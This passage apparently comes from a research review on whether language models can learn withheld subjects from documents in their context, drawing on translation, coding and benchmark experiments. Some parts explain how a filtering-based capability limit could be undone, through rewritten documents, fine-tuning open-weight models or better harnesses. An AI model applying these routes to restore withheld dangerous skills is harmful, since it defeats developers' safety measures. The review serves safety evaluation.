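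Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) took this further in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They distinguished task recognition, which is working out which familiar task a prompt is about, from task learning, which is picking up a new connection between inputs and labels. They tested three families of models on 16 collections of text-sorting problems, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. Some prompts had correct labels. Others had random labels, so a rave review might be labelled "negative" and the model could rely only on task recognition. A third kind had no instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, so a model had to work out from the demonstrations that, say, 1 stood for a good review and 0 for a bad one.

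With random labels, accuracy was above chance even for the smallest models, but it barely improved with larger models or more demonstrations. With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly however many demonstrations they received, while large models improved steadily with more. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B did as well with the symbols as with correct ordinary labels. The researchers assigned the symbols anew for every prompt, so the large models learned something they could not have learned in pretraining.

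The models learned quite little. A model that sorts reviews into 1 and 0 can already distinguish praise from complaint, and the prompt only gives the two groups new names. The models improved more slowly on harder problems, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that what they called task learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which a model matches patterns in the prompt to concepts from pretraining.

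*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning is worse where the competition is stronger.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a test in which a model has to combine pieces of new information. Each prompt adds endings to made-up words. It might show that *-or* means "big", *-il* means "small", *-um* means "one" and *-nak* means "many". It then gives examples of three of the four possible combinations, such as *zud-or-um* for one big *zud*, and asks for many big *wugs*. The right answer is *wug-or-nak*, but a model that copies the ending of the nearest example produces *wug-or-um*.

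Of 17 models, six strongly favoured the copied answer, eight strongly favoured the correct one, and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference, since a model with 12 billion weights copied and one with 1.7 billion applied the rule. One model was also tested at many points during its pretraining. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, its answers came to depend more on what the question asked for than on the nearest example. It did better than chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could write the correct form without a list of options only after about 3.6 trillion. It could carry out the separate parts of the task long before it could combine them.

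This test is closer to learning a withheld subject than tests that only rename familiar categories, although its rule is still very simple. It also shows that two models given the same prompt can differ in kind, with one applying the definitions and the other repeating something similar from the prompt.

### Does it count as learning?

Whether this counts as learning depends partly on the definition. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) used a standard definition from the mathematical theory of learning, under which a system has learned a task from examples if its error rate very probably stays below some limit on new cases, including cases drawn in a different way from the examples. The definition does not specify how the system must do this, so the weights need not change. The paper concluded that in-context learning is a form of learning, and that experiments are needed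 to establish what it can learn.

The experiments tested four models, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, on nine artificial tasks, with up to 100 examples in the prompt. Most were yes-or-no questions about strings of symbols, mazes or the operations of a vending machine. Five per cent of the answers were deliberately wrong, so a model that had learned a task perfectly would score 95%.

The models did best with 50 to 100 examples, far more than people usually put in a prompt. Their best average accuracy was 94% on finding a particular sequence inside a longer string, 61% on checking whether one string was the reverse of another (guessing would give 50%), and 16% on calculating a vending machine's final balance. On half the tasks, simple older methods such as decision trees did better than the models' average. Accuracy fell when the test cases differed from the examples, for instance by being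 longer, and it fell most when the prompt told the models to write out their reasoning.

One type of prompt gave the models a formal statement of the rules that generated the data, which is a little like giving them the program in Qiu and colleagues' proof. The formal rules made almost no difference. GPT-4o averaged 58% with them and 56% with an ordinary description. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem requires the model to write out its steps and these prompts asked for an immediate answer. But it shows how much a model that people actually use can differ from the one in the proof.

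de Wynter did not test reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and expected them to do much better on these tasks. The results therefore say little about the limits of current models. The method of testing on cases unlike the examples is still useful for judging a capability limit. A user who supplies fifty examples may get good answers to similar questions and poor answers to unusual ones, and unusual cases are often where expertise matters.

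### What theory leaves open

Theory shows that even after a subject is perfectly removed, a model may be able to rebuild it from what remains, and that at least some networks can learn from examples to do tasks beyond those they were trained on. But a developer can't predict from these results whether a given model will learn a given subject from a document that someone might paste in. That depends on how much related knowledge the filter left behind, how clearly the document explains the subject, and how well the model combines new information. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, still describes in-context learning as poorly understood.

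Models can perform well below what the proofs allow. *CL-bench* (2026) contains 1,899 realistic tasks that require a model to learn new knowledge from the context and apply it. The best model in the original tests, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. Every prompt contained the necessary knowledge, so most of the failures must have come from what the model did with it.

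## Experiments on translating a language the model had not seen

Researchers cannot settle by theory alone whether a given model will learn a subject from a document, so they have run experiments, many of them on translation. Most languages have very little text on the web, so a model can have learned little about them in pretraining, but linguists have written reference grammars for many of them. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 1,904 languages with a detailed grammar of at least 300 pages. A researcher can paste a grammar into the context, ask for translations, and see how much better the model does than without it.

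### Kalamang and its grammar book

In Machine Translation from One Book (2023), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested models on Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no written text. The linguist Eline Visser had described the language in a 500-page grammar. They gave the models a word list, translated sentence pairs and material from her grammar, then tested them on 100 sentences, half into Kalamang and half into English.

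A reference grammar mixes examples with explanations. One of Visser's examples begins *bal se sor=at na* and describes a dog eating a fish. Beneath it she gives the meaning of each part, showing that *bal* is "dog", *sor* is "fish" and the ending *at* marks the fish as the object, followed by an English translation. The explanations discuss such endings. Visser wrote them for other linguists and did not design the book to teach anyone to speak Kalamang.

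Tanzer and colleagues scored the translations from 0 to 100 with chrF, which counts the short runs of characters that a translation shares with a reference translation. The measure is easy to compute and needs no Kalamang speaker, but it is crude. A wrong word can earn credit, since "dish" shares two of its three letter pairs with "fish", and a nearly right word can earn nothing, since "frog" shares none with "toad". A later version, chrF++, also counts whole words and pairs of words, so it is more sensitive to word order.

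The models of 2023 could not take in the whole book at once, so the researchers gave them selected passages. Shaw and colleagues report a score of 45.8 for translation into Kalamang with this method. A linguist who did the same task scored 57.0. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process a million tokens at once, received the entire book and scored 59.1.

Shaw and colleagues describe the Gemini score as better than human, but Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, write that the models fell short of the human learner in both studies. The two groups may be using different measures, because Google also collected human ratings of the translations. A gap of two points means little on a test this small. Shaw and colleagues later ran another model on Kalamang and reported a standard deviation of about three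 points in its score.

The human score is also a weak baseline. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that the test sentences were short and easy, and that the human learner may have picked up some Kalamang from the test itself. Google had this learner, who was not fluent, rate both Gemini's translations and the learner's own.

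### Examples or explanations?

Aycock and colleagues wanted to know which part of the book the models were using. They separated by hand the example sentences and word pairs, about 18,000 words, from the explanatory prose, about 81,000 words. They then gave different parts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper relative of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and scored its translations with chrF++ on all 100 test sentences in both directions.

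| Material in the prompt | Length (thousands of tokens) | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81.3 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 9.0 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples only | 18.3 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99.6 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five sentence pairs for each word to translate | 0.8 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| Whole book and 400 further sentence pairs | 113.4 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

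The examples alone did as well as the whole book for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book did 3.6 points better. That gain may have come from the Kalamang words mentioned in the explanations rather than from what they explain, because Aycock and colleagues found that they could predict a prompt's score from the share of the test vocabulary that appeared in it. When they set out the examples more clearly, with notes on the meaning of each part, the gap shrank to 0.7 points.

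The word list did better than the explanations, although it contains no grammar. More strikingly, fewer than a thousand tokens of well-chosen sentence pairs beat the whole book for translation into Kalamang (sixth row of the table). Useful passages can be hard to find in a long document. The model already knew some Guarani, and adding a whole grammar book lowered its score for translating into the language from 26.6 to 22.2.

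Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned a small translation model with 1.3 billion weights on the book's examples, which took an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but only 28.6 into English. Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to acquire it applies here. A specialised translation program that could not read a grammar reached nearly the same score, so the score alone cannot show that Gemini had learned Kalamang grammar by reading about it.

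Grammatical information helped with other tasks. The model had to tell a Kalamang sentence from a copy with some of its words swapped or shuffled, and to label each part of a word with its meaning or grammatical role, as Visser does in her examples. Aycock and colleagues replaced her prose with a structured list of the language's features, such as its word order and noun cases. With this list and the examples, the model labelled 46.1% of the parts correctly, against 45.4% with the examples alone, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone. The list also raised accuracy at spotting altered sentences by up to three points. These gains are small, but they suggest that the format of the information matters as well as its content.

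Models may still be able to learn from explanations despite these results. Aycock and colleagues say that their experiments do not show that models fail to understand books in general. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, add that removing the examples from a grammar may confuse a model, since the prose was written around them. The models tested were also from 2024.

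*Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) also questions whether a model given the Kalamang book worked out the grammar from it. Its own attempt to help models translate languages with little data had largely negative results.

### Kanuri, judged by its speakers

Aycock and colleagues could not recruit proficient Kalamang speakers to judge the translations. Shaw and colleagues instead chose Kanuri, for which they could recruit proficient speakers. About 9.7 million people in and around north-eastern Nigeria speak Kanuri, but little digital text exists in it. Shaw and colleagues scanned a 373-page grammar from 1981 and had people correct the scanned text by hand. They took 2,001 sentence pairs from the grammar and added a published dictionary.

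Shaw and colleagues first tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that also accepts about a million tokens, on Kalamang. It scored 17.4 chrF with no material, 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with sentence pairs and 58.2 with both. The grammar did much better here than the explanations did in Aycock and colleagues' test, but the two conditions probably differ. For Kanuri, at least, Shaw and colleagues left the example sentences in the grammar they gave the model.

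The Kanuri sentences were harder than textbook ones. One, for example, was about a graduate who decides to travel aimlessly. Native speakers translated two sets of 1,000 English sentences into Kanuri, one based on dictionary words and the other on terms used in health care and humanitarian aid. Shaw and colleagues expected the grammar to be most useful for the humanitarian set, because its subject matter was furthest from the examples in the book.

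GPT-4.1 did not score higher with the full grammar than with only the sentence pairs. On the dictionary set, it scored 13.6 chrF with no material, 17.7 with the dictionary and the full grammar, and 19.2 with the dictionary and only the sentence pairs. On the humanitarian set, the scores were 16.0, 23.4 and 24.3. The results give no sign that the grammar's explanations helped, but they do not show that the explanations did harm, because most of the differences between the grammar and the sentence pairs were within one standard deviation.

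To test fluency, the researchers showed Kanuri speakers a model's translation beside a native speaker's, without labels, and asked which was more natural. To test meaning, they had other Kanuri speakers translate both versions back into English, and an English speaker chose the one closer to the original. The researchers scaled the results so that 100% would mean the judges could not tell the model's translations from the native speaker's. The model's best results were 15% for fluency and 35% for meaning, which means the judges preferred its version in about 8% and 18% of pairs. In one failure, advice to keep away from a person shouting in public was translated back into English as a remark about people who investigate where meetings take place.

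Shaw and colleagues also asked a linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri to translate 102 of the dictionary-based sentences using the grammar book, its examples and the dictionary. He worked out the grammar of each English sentence, looked up the words, and consulted the relevant sections of the book. He scored 19.3, almost the same as GPT-4.1 with the sentence pairs. The judges rated his translations slightly below the model's for both fluency and meaning.

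This comparison includes only one human, but it suggests another explanation for the model's low scores. If a trained linguist does no better with the same documents, the documents may not contain enough information for anyone to translate such sentences well. A capability limit might then persist after a textbook becomes available because the textbook leaves too much out, even if the model learns nearly everything in it.

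### When the model already knows the language

Kanuri may not have been strictly new to GPT-4.1. Google Translate added the language in 2024, and the model's pretraining data may have included some Kanuri. Researchers call it contamination when training data contains material that a test treats as new.

People can easily mistake a model's prior knowledge of a language for learning from a prompt. In 2024 a user reported that Claude 3 Opus, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had learned Circassian, a language of the Caucasus, from a prompt. The user later published a correction, because the model had already known some Circassian. The translations may have been as good as the user first thought, but they were no longer evidence that the model had learned the language from the prompt.

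Researchers can check for earlier knowledge of a language by testing the model without the material. In such closed-book tests on Kalamang, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 11.0 and GPT-4.1 scored 17.4, which makes substantial earlier knowledge unlikely. But a closed-book test can miss knowledge that a model has. The experiments with random labels showed that examples in a prompt can help a model identify a familiar task without teaching it anything new. Similarly, a model that produces nothing sensible without examples might do better once a few have shown it which language and format to use, and the researcher would then wrongly conclude that the examples had taught it the language.

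Marmonier and colleagues note that even a language with no presence on the web will probably resemble a better-documented one, through borrowed words or a common ancestor. A model that has never seen the language can therefore guess some of it correctly. Nobody outside the company that trained the model can easily check what the model has seen.

The problem gets worse over time. Visser's grammar and many papers that discuss the Kalamang test are free to download, so each new generation of models is more likely to have been trained on some of them. *SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) leaves text from the test out of its appendix to avoid leaking it.

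Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, test on five "unseen" languages, including Guarani and Wolof. The word can be misleading, because they use it to mean absent from their own fine-tuning data, not from the original models' pretraining data. Aycock and colleagues counted Guarani among the languages that models had seen.

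Contamination makes it hard to tell which premise of the argument for a capability limit has failed. Suppose a user seems to restore a filtered subject by giving the model two pages of text. The filter may have missed some passages, in which case a better filter might fix the problem. But if the model learned the subject from the pages, a better filter would not help. To tell these cases apart, researchers need material that the model cannot have seen.

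### Languages made for the test

Marmonier and colleagues made such material by disguising French and Latin with a cipher. French *cheval*, "horse", became *jeugzorc*. Each letter always had the same replacement within a given language, which kept regular endings regular and preserved the grammar. Language models can decode ciphers that swap one letter for another, so the researchers replaced some letters with pairs of letters. In some of the invented languages they also reversed the order of the text. Each of the 1,400 basic test items had its own cipher, so each appeared to be in a different language.

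One rule in the test was that French nouns ending in *-al* usually change to *-aux* in the plural, though some take *-s*. A model translating "the large horses" received the words for "horse" and "large" from the dictionary. It might also receive the passage explaining the rule, or only the translated examples from that passage. Most nouns in the dictionary never appeared in the grammar text, so the model had to work out which rule applied instead of copying a form.

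Marmonier and colleagues found that the explanations did help measurably in this test, though less as the grammar became more complex. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on worked solutions based on French grammar. The model improved considerably, but the improvement did not carry over well to unfamiliar types of grammar or to harder rules.

Petty and colleagues went further and generated whole languages from scratch. They wrote each pair of languages as one set of paired rules, which linguists call a synchronous context-free grammar. A small example for English and Japanese has a rule that puts the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese. With paired vocabulary, such as "the box" and *hako wo*, the rules turn "I open the box" into *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*. In the experiment, both vocabularies were newly invented words.

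Each prompt contained the grammar's rules, the vocabulary and a sentence to translate. The grammar also generates the correct translation, so the researchers could check whether the answer matched it exactly. They tested models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Google's smaller Gemma 3 models, with grammars of 25 to nearly 10,000 rules and sentences of 3 to 50 words.

GPT-5 was almost perfect on the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy dropped sharply as the grammars grew towards the several thousand words that a human language needs, and less steeply as the sentences got longer. Changing the order of subject, verb and object made almost no difference, even with an order that fewer than 1% of the world's languages use. GPT-5 did worse when verbs had to agree with their subjects in the target language but not in the source language. It did best with the Latin alphabet, less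 well with Cyrillic and worse again with Hebrew. When the Hebrew words carried vowel marks, it failed almost completely.

The usual overlap measures made these translations look much better than they were, which is a reason to treat the Kalamang scores with caution. However, an exact match would be too strict a test for Kalamang, because a real sentence usually has several acceptable translations.

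The most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the target vocabulary, inventing words, and leaving words untranslated. GPT-5 could follow the rule for reordering a sentence, so much of the difficulty seems to have been in finding the right entries in a long list and copying them accurately. The same model might do much better if given only the relevant entries, as in the short prompts for Kalamang.

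Petty and colleagues disagree with Aycock and colleagues and conclude that models can use descriptions of a language to translate. The two findings are compatible. Petty and colleagues' generated prompts contained no translated sentences to imitate, so the models had to use the rules, which were complete and precise. A real grammar has examples, which are easier for a model to use than its long and incomplete explanations. What a model learns from a document therefore depends on how the document presents its subject, and a user who wants to undo a limit on a model's capabilities can rewrite the document or ask another model to do so.

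### Training a model to use the book, and to keep it

The other 2026 studies used Kalamang itself and small models of 3 to 8 billion weights. They therefore provide little evidence of how well today's strongest systems would do with the book, but they show how much someone can change what a model gets from it.

Šnajdr and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a form of fine-tuning in which a program scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training prompts contained dictionary entries, a few sentence pairs and grammar excerpts for eleven languages and dialects, and the program scored translations with chrF. They aimed to teach the general skill of using such material. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the reference translations.

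On five languages that were not in the fine-tuning data, a model with four billion weights, given the material, averaged 18 points before fine-tuning, 27 after reinforcement learning and 9 after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning had done better on the training languages, so it had taught the model those languages but weakened its ability to use a dictionary for others. Without the material, the model trained by reinforcement learning fell to about 12 and the original model to about 13, but the one with ordinary fine-tuning rose to about 14, so the material had been hindering it. One Kalamang sentence means that Rustam wanted to bathe but felt cold. The model trained by reinforcement learning translated it as "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold" with the material and "Rustam sees and hears the sound" without it.

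The researchers then trained and tested the model with one kind of material missing at a time. For translation into Kalamang, the score was 34.6 with all the material, 33.2 without the grammar excerpts, 27.3 without the sentence pairs and 26.3 without the dictionary. The grammar excerpts still contributed least, two years after Aycock and colleagues' study and even with training aimed at using all the material. A version trained without any of the material but given it in the test scored 28, while a version trained with the material but tested without it scored 17.

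This matters for limits on models whose weights are public. A developer might filter a subject out of the training data and find that the released model learns it badly from documents. Someone else could then improve the model's use of documents by training it only on other subjects. The evidence covers only translation by small models, so it is uncertain how well such training would work for other tasks or larger models.

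What a model learns from a prompt normally lasts only as long as the conversation, but two methods make it last. As a model reads a text, it builds up numerical notes that it consults as it writes. In *Cartridges* (2025), Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues trained a much smaller set of such notes for a given text and left the model's weights unchanged. They trained the notes on conversations in which the model asked and answered its own questions about the text. For Kalamang, they compressed 484,000 tokens of textbook, more than their eight-billion-weight model could read at once. With the notes, the model scored 11 chrF points higher than when it read the first 130,000 tokens directly, and it matched its score from reading a selection of the best passages.

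Asawa and colleagues trained a model to store a document's contents in its weights. Their program breaks a text into small pieces of information, writes questions that need those pieces, and has the model answer with the relevant pieces in its context. It then trains the model to give the same answers without them. The method needs only the text and three sample questions. In three tests, including one on Kalamang, the trained model without the text roughly matched or beat the same model reading the text. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can therefore give it lasting knowledge of a document without collecting a large set of training examples.

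### From languages to dangerous skills

None of these experiments involves a dangerous subject, and translation differs from dangerous skills in ways that could make a limit on AI capabilities look stronger or weaker than it is.

Vocabulary is arbitrary, so a model cannot infer from other languages that *sor* means "fish", and the prompt has to supply the word. This is one reason scores rose with the share of the vocabulary that a prompt covered. Science is less arbitrary, and a model that has lost one topic in chemistry could work out part of it from the neighbouring topics, as in Shumailov and colleagues' tiger example. In this respect, the language experiments probably make learning from a document look harder than it would be for a withheld branch of a science.

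However, the models had already learned to translate many languages in pretraining, and the grammar book gave them new words and rules for a familiar task. A withheld skill may be a kind of work the model has not practised, and experiments with unfamiliar programming languages and invented games come closer to testing that. Some skills also depend on handling materials and noticing when something has gone wrong, which a written translation test does not measure.

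If models learn more from worked examples than from general explanations, then solved problems, laboratory records and transcripts of experts at work may do more to undo a limit than a textbook would. This could affect what a developer should try to keep out of reach. The evidence comes mostly from translation, where an example supplies vocabulary along with grammar, so the finding may not hold for other subjects. In Marmonier and colleagues' test, where the dictionary supplied the vocabulary separately, explanations helped somewhat.

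A translation that gets two-thirds of the words right may still tell the reader what a sentence is about, and chrF gives it partial credit, but a procedure with one wrong quantity may fail altogether. Exact-match scores are a better guide to procedural work, and in Petty and colleagues' experiment they fell steeply when the reference material grew long.

The human scores on Kalamang and Kanuri come from people who worked from the same books as the models, so they help show whether a model learns from a document as well as a person does. To judge the danger of a failed limit, one would want to compare people who have only the document with people who also have the model. That comparison would measure how much the model adds for someone who already has a manual, which the translation studies did not measure.

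## Experiments on code, rules and games absent from training

Programming, unlike translation, would be a new kind of work for a model trained only on text from before the first digital computers. Researchers call a model trained only on old text a vintage language model. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained one called talkie, which has 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They then tested whether it could write programs in Python, which dates from 1991.

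### Teaching Python to a model from 1930

The training text came from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues tested coding with HumanEval, in which each problem gives the opening line of a Python function and a short description of what it should do, and the model has to write the rest. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples and gave the model 100 attempts at each problem. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct.

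They trained a series of vintage models with different amounts of computing power, and for each one a modern twin with the same design, trained on web text that includes a great deal of code. The twins were far better at writing programs. The vintage models improved slowly and steadily with more computing power, but every program they got right was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

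Their best example involves a shift cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, so that *a* becomes *f*, and talkie had to write the decoding function. It answered correctly by copying the encoding function and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is plausible, because people wrote about inverse operations long before 1931 and the model only had to connect the idea to a new notation. But a model with 100 attempts might also make the right one-character change by luck. A program that needed several new lines would be better evidence, and the vintage models wrote none.

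The missing code is probably not the only reason the twins did better. Software transcribed the old text from scanned pages and made many mistakes. In a controlled experiment, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on text like this reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. On tests of language understanding and numeracy, talkie did about as well as its twin, so removing everything written since 1930 did not leave it generally incapable.

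Later facts got into the training text, although a date seems easier to filter by than a subject. Some documents have the wrong date in their records, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. The classifier that Levine and colleagues built to find anachronisms missed some. In one conversation, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws he had signed. It also had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Any text about programming that got through the same way would make talkie look better at learning from a prompt than it is, though its poor results suggest that its training text contained little or none.

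Modern influence also entered talkie through the training that made it a conversation partner. Levine and colleagues had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie towards the answers Claude rated highly. After this training, an earlier version with 7 billion weights answered in lists, like a web article. A developer who withholds a subject from pretraining could lose some of the benefit by using an unfiltered model in later training.

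Other groups have built models with early cutoffs. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents the Classical Chinese model of that name as a tool for research on knowledge cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several such models by how many bits they need to encode each byte of text, with better prediction taking fewer bits. The basic version of talkie needs 1.14 bits per byte for text from before its cutoff and 1.61 for later text. The 1913 model needs 1.24 and 1.60. Despite the leaks, both models predict later text considerably less well.

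Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at about the level of GPT-3 in summer 2026, which could have shown whether the slow improvement in coding continues. *A Language Model from 1913*, which appeared in June, still compares only the version with 13 billion weights, and talkie's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed three models, all of that size. The evidence of a trend with scale therefore comes from fairly small models and very easy programs.

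### Fine-tuning on code

Prompting gave the vintage model talkie very little programming ability, but fine-tuning gave it nearly as much as its modern twin. In *talkie-web-coder*, on Hugging Face, ricdomolm reports fine-tuning both models in the same way on 100,000 step-by-step records of software engineering work. On a 446-problem version of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real faults in Python projects, talkie then solved 4.5% on average and its modern twin 5.8%.

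These averages come to about 20 and 26 repairs. According to *talkie-1930-coder*, the vintage model solved between 16 and 23 in its five runs, while the modern one solved 23 in each of two runs and 31 in a third. The gap is small and uncertain, and both models are so weak at this work that the test may not reveal a larger difference in what they know. Still, a model that had probably never been trained on a program learned to repair a few real ones. To do so, it needed many thousands of records of someone else doing the work, which a user with one manual does not have. For a dangerous skill, such records may not exist, or their owners may guard them.

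Fine-tuning works with less material when the model already knows how to program. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) describes teaching models algorithms that the researchers had invented. The training set had nine examples, all in Python, made by combining three descriptions with three versions of the code. The researchers then asked for the same algorithms in nine other programming languages. Capable models wrote each algorithm in more than one of these languages. A control model trained on the same nine examples learned the algorithm in Python but never used it in another language, even in languages it knew.

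*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) tests models on Gleam and MoonBit, two programming languages with very little code to train on. It compares further training (fine-tuning) with prompts that contain either worked examples or passages found by a search program. On Gleam, fine-tuned open-weight models often beat commercial models given only prompts. After fine-tuning, Qwen 3 32B solved 23.6% of HumanEval problems in Gleam. On MoonBit, OpenAI's o3-mini did slightly better with prompting alone than the fine-tuned Qwen model.

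Continued pretraining on raw text also worked. A model with 8 billion weights trained this way on MoonBit text solved 36.8% of the HumanEval problems, against 34.8% for the fine-tuned model four times its size. The difference is too small to matter, but continued pretraining can use whole files of code and documentation as they are, while fine-tuning needs somebody to write descriptions of programs paired with correct code.

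### Learning from invented documents

The main idea of CL-bench, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026, is that a newly invented subject cannot have appeared in a model's training data. Experts wrote its 1,899 tasks around 500 contexts. Some contexts are wholly invented, such as the legal system of a fictional country with its own precedents. Others alter real material, such as by changing a scientific definition, or use recent and obscure documents. Each context took about 20 hours of work, and the average length is 10,400 tokens. Without the context, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks.

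The altered documents are a useful test because the model has to follow their definitions even when it learned different ones in pretraining. That is harder than learning something new, and a subject withheld from training is usually new to the model. In this respect, CL-bench may make learning from a document look harder than it would be for a model whose training data was filtered.

GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 23.7%, among ten of the strongest models of the time, which averaged 17.2%. Dou and colleagues divided the tasks into four groups, shown here with results rounded to whole numbers.

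| What the context contains | Tasks | Checks per task | Average of ten models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge, such as law or finance | 663 | 16.7 | 18% | 25% |
| Rules, such as a game or programming language | 566 | 14.6 | 17% | 24% |
| Procedures, such as a product manual | 471 | 20.1 | 19% | 24% |
| Data or simulations with laws to discover | 199 | 13.7 | 12% | 18% |

The scores are low partly because an answer counts only if it passes every yes-or-no check that experts wrote for the task. In one task, a user wants a drone to deliver dangerous cargo in gusting wind and demands a command that would bypass the safety checks. The drone's documentation contains no such command. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command and proposed a safe alternative, but it left out a compulsory request for airspace and did not specify which drone should fly or where. It passed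 two of the four checks and scored zero.

If an average task has 16.6 checks and a model has the same independent 92% chance of passing each, it would solve about 24% of the tasks, which is GPT-5.1's score. A 99% chance would still leave 15% of tasks unsolved. Real failures are not independent, though. A results tracker, Wizwand's *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)*, lists a system built on GPT-5 mini that passed 63.4% of the checks and solved 26% of the tasks. If its failures had been spread evenly, it would have solved almost none, so it must have passed every check on some tasks and failed many on others.

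The checks also cover more than learning. Dou and colleagues found that 35% of GPT-5.1's failures included format errors, where the answer broke an explicit instruction about its layout. But the model also ignored something in the context in 55% of its failures and misapplied something in 62%. (The percentages add up to more than 100 because an answer can have several faults.) Strict scoring therefore hides some partial success, but models also often failed to use the information they were given.

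The last group in the table is the hardest even though its tasks have the fewest checks, so scoring does not explain its difficulty. In the other groups, a model mostly has to apply something the context states, while in this one it has to find a law itself, from measurements or by working within a simulation. Dou and colleagues conclude that such inference is harder for models than applying stated rules. The results within the group are mixed, however. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, better than its average for the whole test, but only 16.8% of those based on observations.

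As in the translation experiments, scores depended heavily on how a document presented its subject. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved looking up and applying legal rules in a document resembling a reference manual, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. Models did much worse on tasks that required legal judgement about a complicated situation, with one model scoring more than 25 percentage points lower. Every model also scored lower with longer contexts. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion test of 405 tasks based on less orderly material, namely messages, fragmented notes and records of people's activities.

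The February scores are out of date because developers have released several generations of models since then. 字母榜's *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026), a Chinese news report from July, describes how the technology company Tencent compared its new Hy3 model with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on measures that included learning from context. The best later score for CL-bench itself on Wizwand's list is the 26% from May. It came from a small model with additional software, so it is not a fair measure of how far the strongest models have come. The same model scored from 12% to 26% depending on the software. Newer versions do not always do better. GPT-5.2 solved 18.1% in February, well below its predecessor GPT-5.1.

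### Learning by playing

A context in CL-bench contains everything a model needs, even where the model has to work out a law from data. ARC-AGI-3 instead tests learning by exploration. Each environment is a small game without instructions, and the player has to discover by playing what the actions do, what the rules are and how to win. People can solve all of the environments.

Frontier models scored below 1% on these games when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. The best score in its paper was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the paper's April revision reported 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize then reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

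ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with a different harness and reported 99.9% on the same day. A harness is the program that connects a model to the test. It shows the model the state of the game, carries out the actions the model chooses, and can manage what remains in the context as the game goes on. The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, so it is the score to compare with the earlier ones. The 99.9% came from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the context. OpenAI described the test as saturated, while ARC Prize said it was not claiming that the model had reached general intelligence.

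The gap of 37 points shows that what a system can learn during use depends partly on how well it keeps track of what it has tried, and that software outside the model can improve that tracking without changing the weights. A developer who tests a capability limit with a plain prompt may therefore underestimate what a user with better software could achieve. Software also affected results on CL-bench, where GPT-5 mini's score with the best software was more than double its score with the worst.

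Learning by acting also changes premise 3, which concerns whether the material will reach the system. In a game, nobody has to supply a document, because the environment's responses are the material. A developer who kept every text about a subject away from a model would still have to consider what the model could find out by trial and error. A model that can run programs can discover how a programming language works from its error messages. The coding test did not give talkie this chance, because talkie made 100 separate attempts and never saw what happened when its programs ran.

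Learning is much easier in the games than in a laboratory. A wrong move uses up one action and the response comes immediately. A biology experiment might take a week to fail, and the result might not show which of twelve steps went wrong. Even so, the rise from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months shows that ability at this kind of learning can change very fast, at least where each attempt takes little time and effort.

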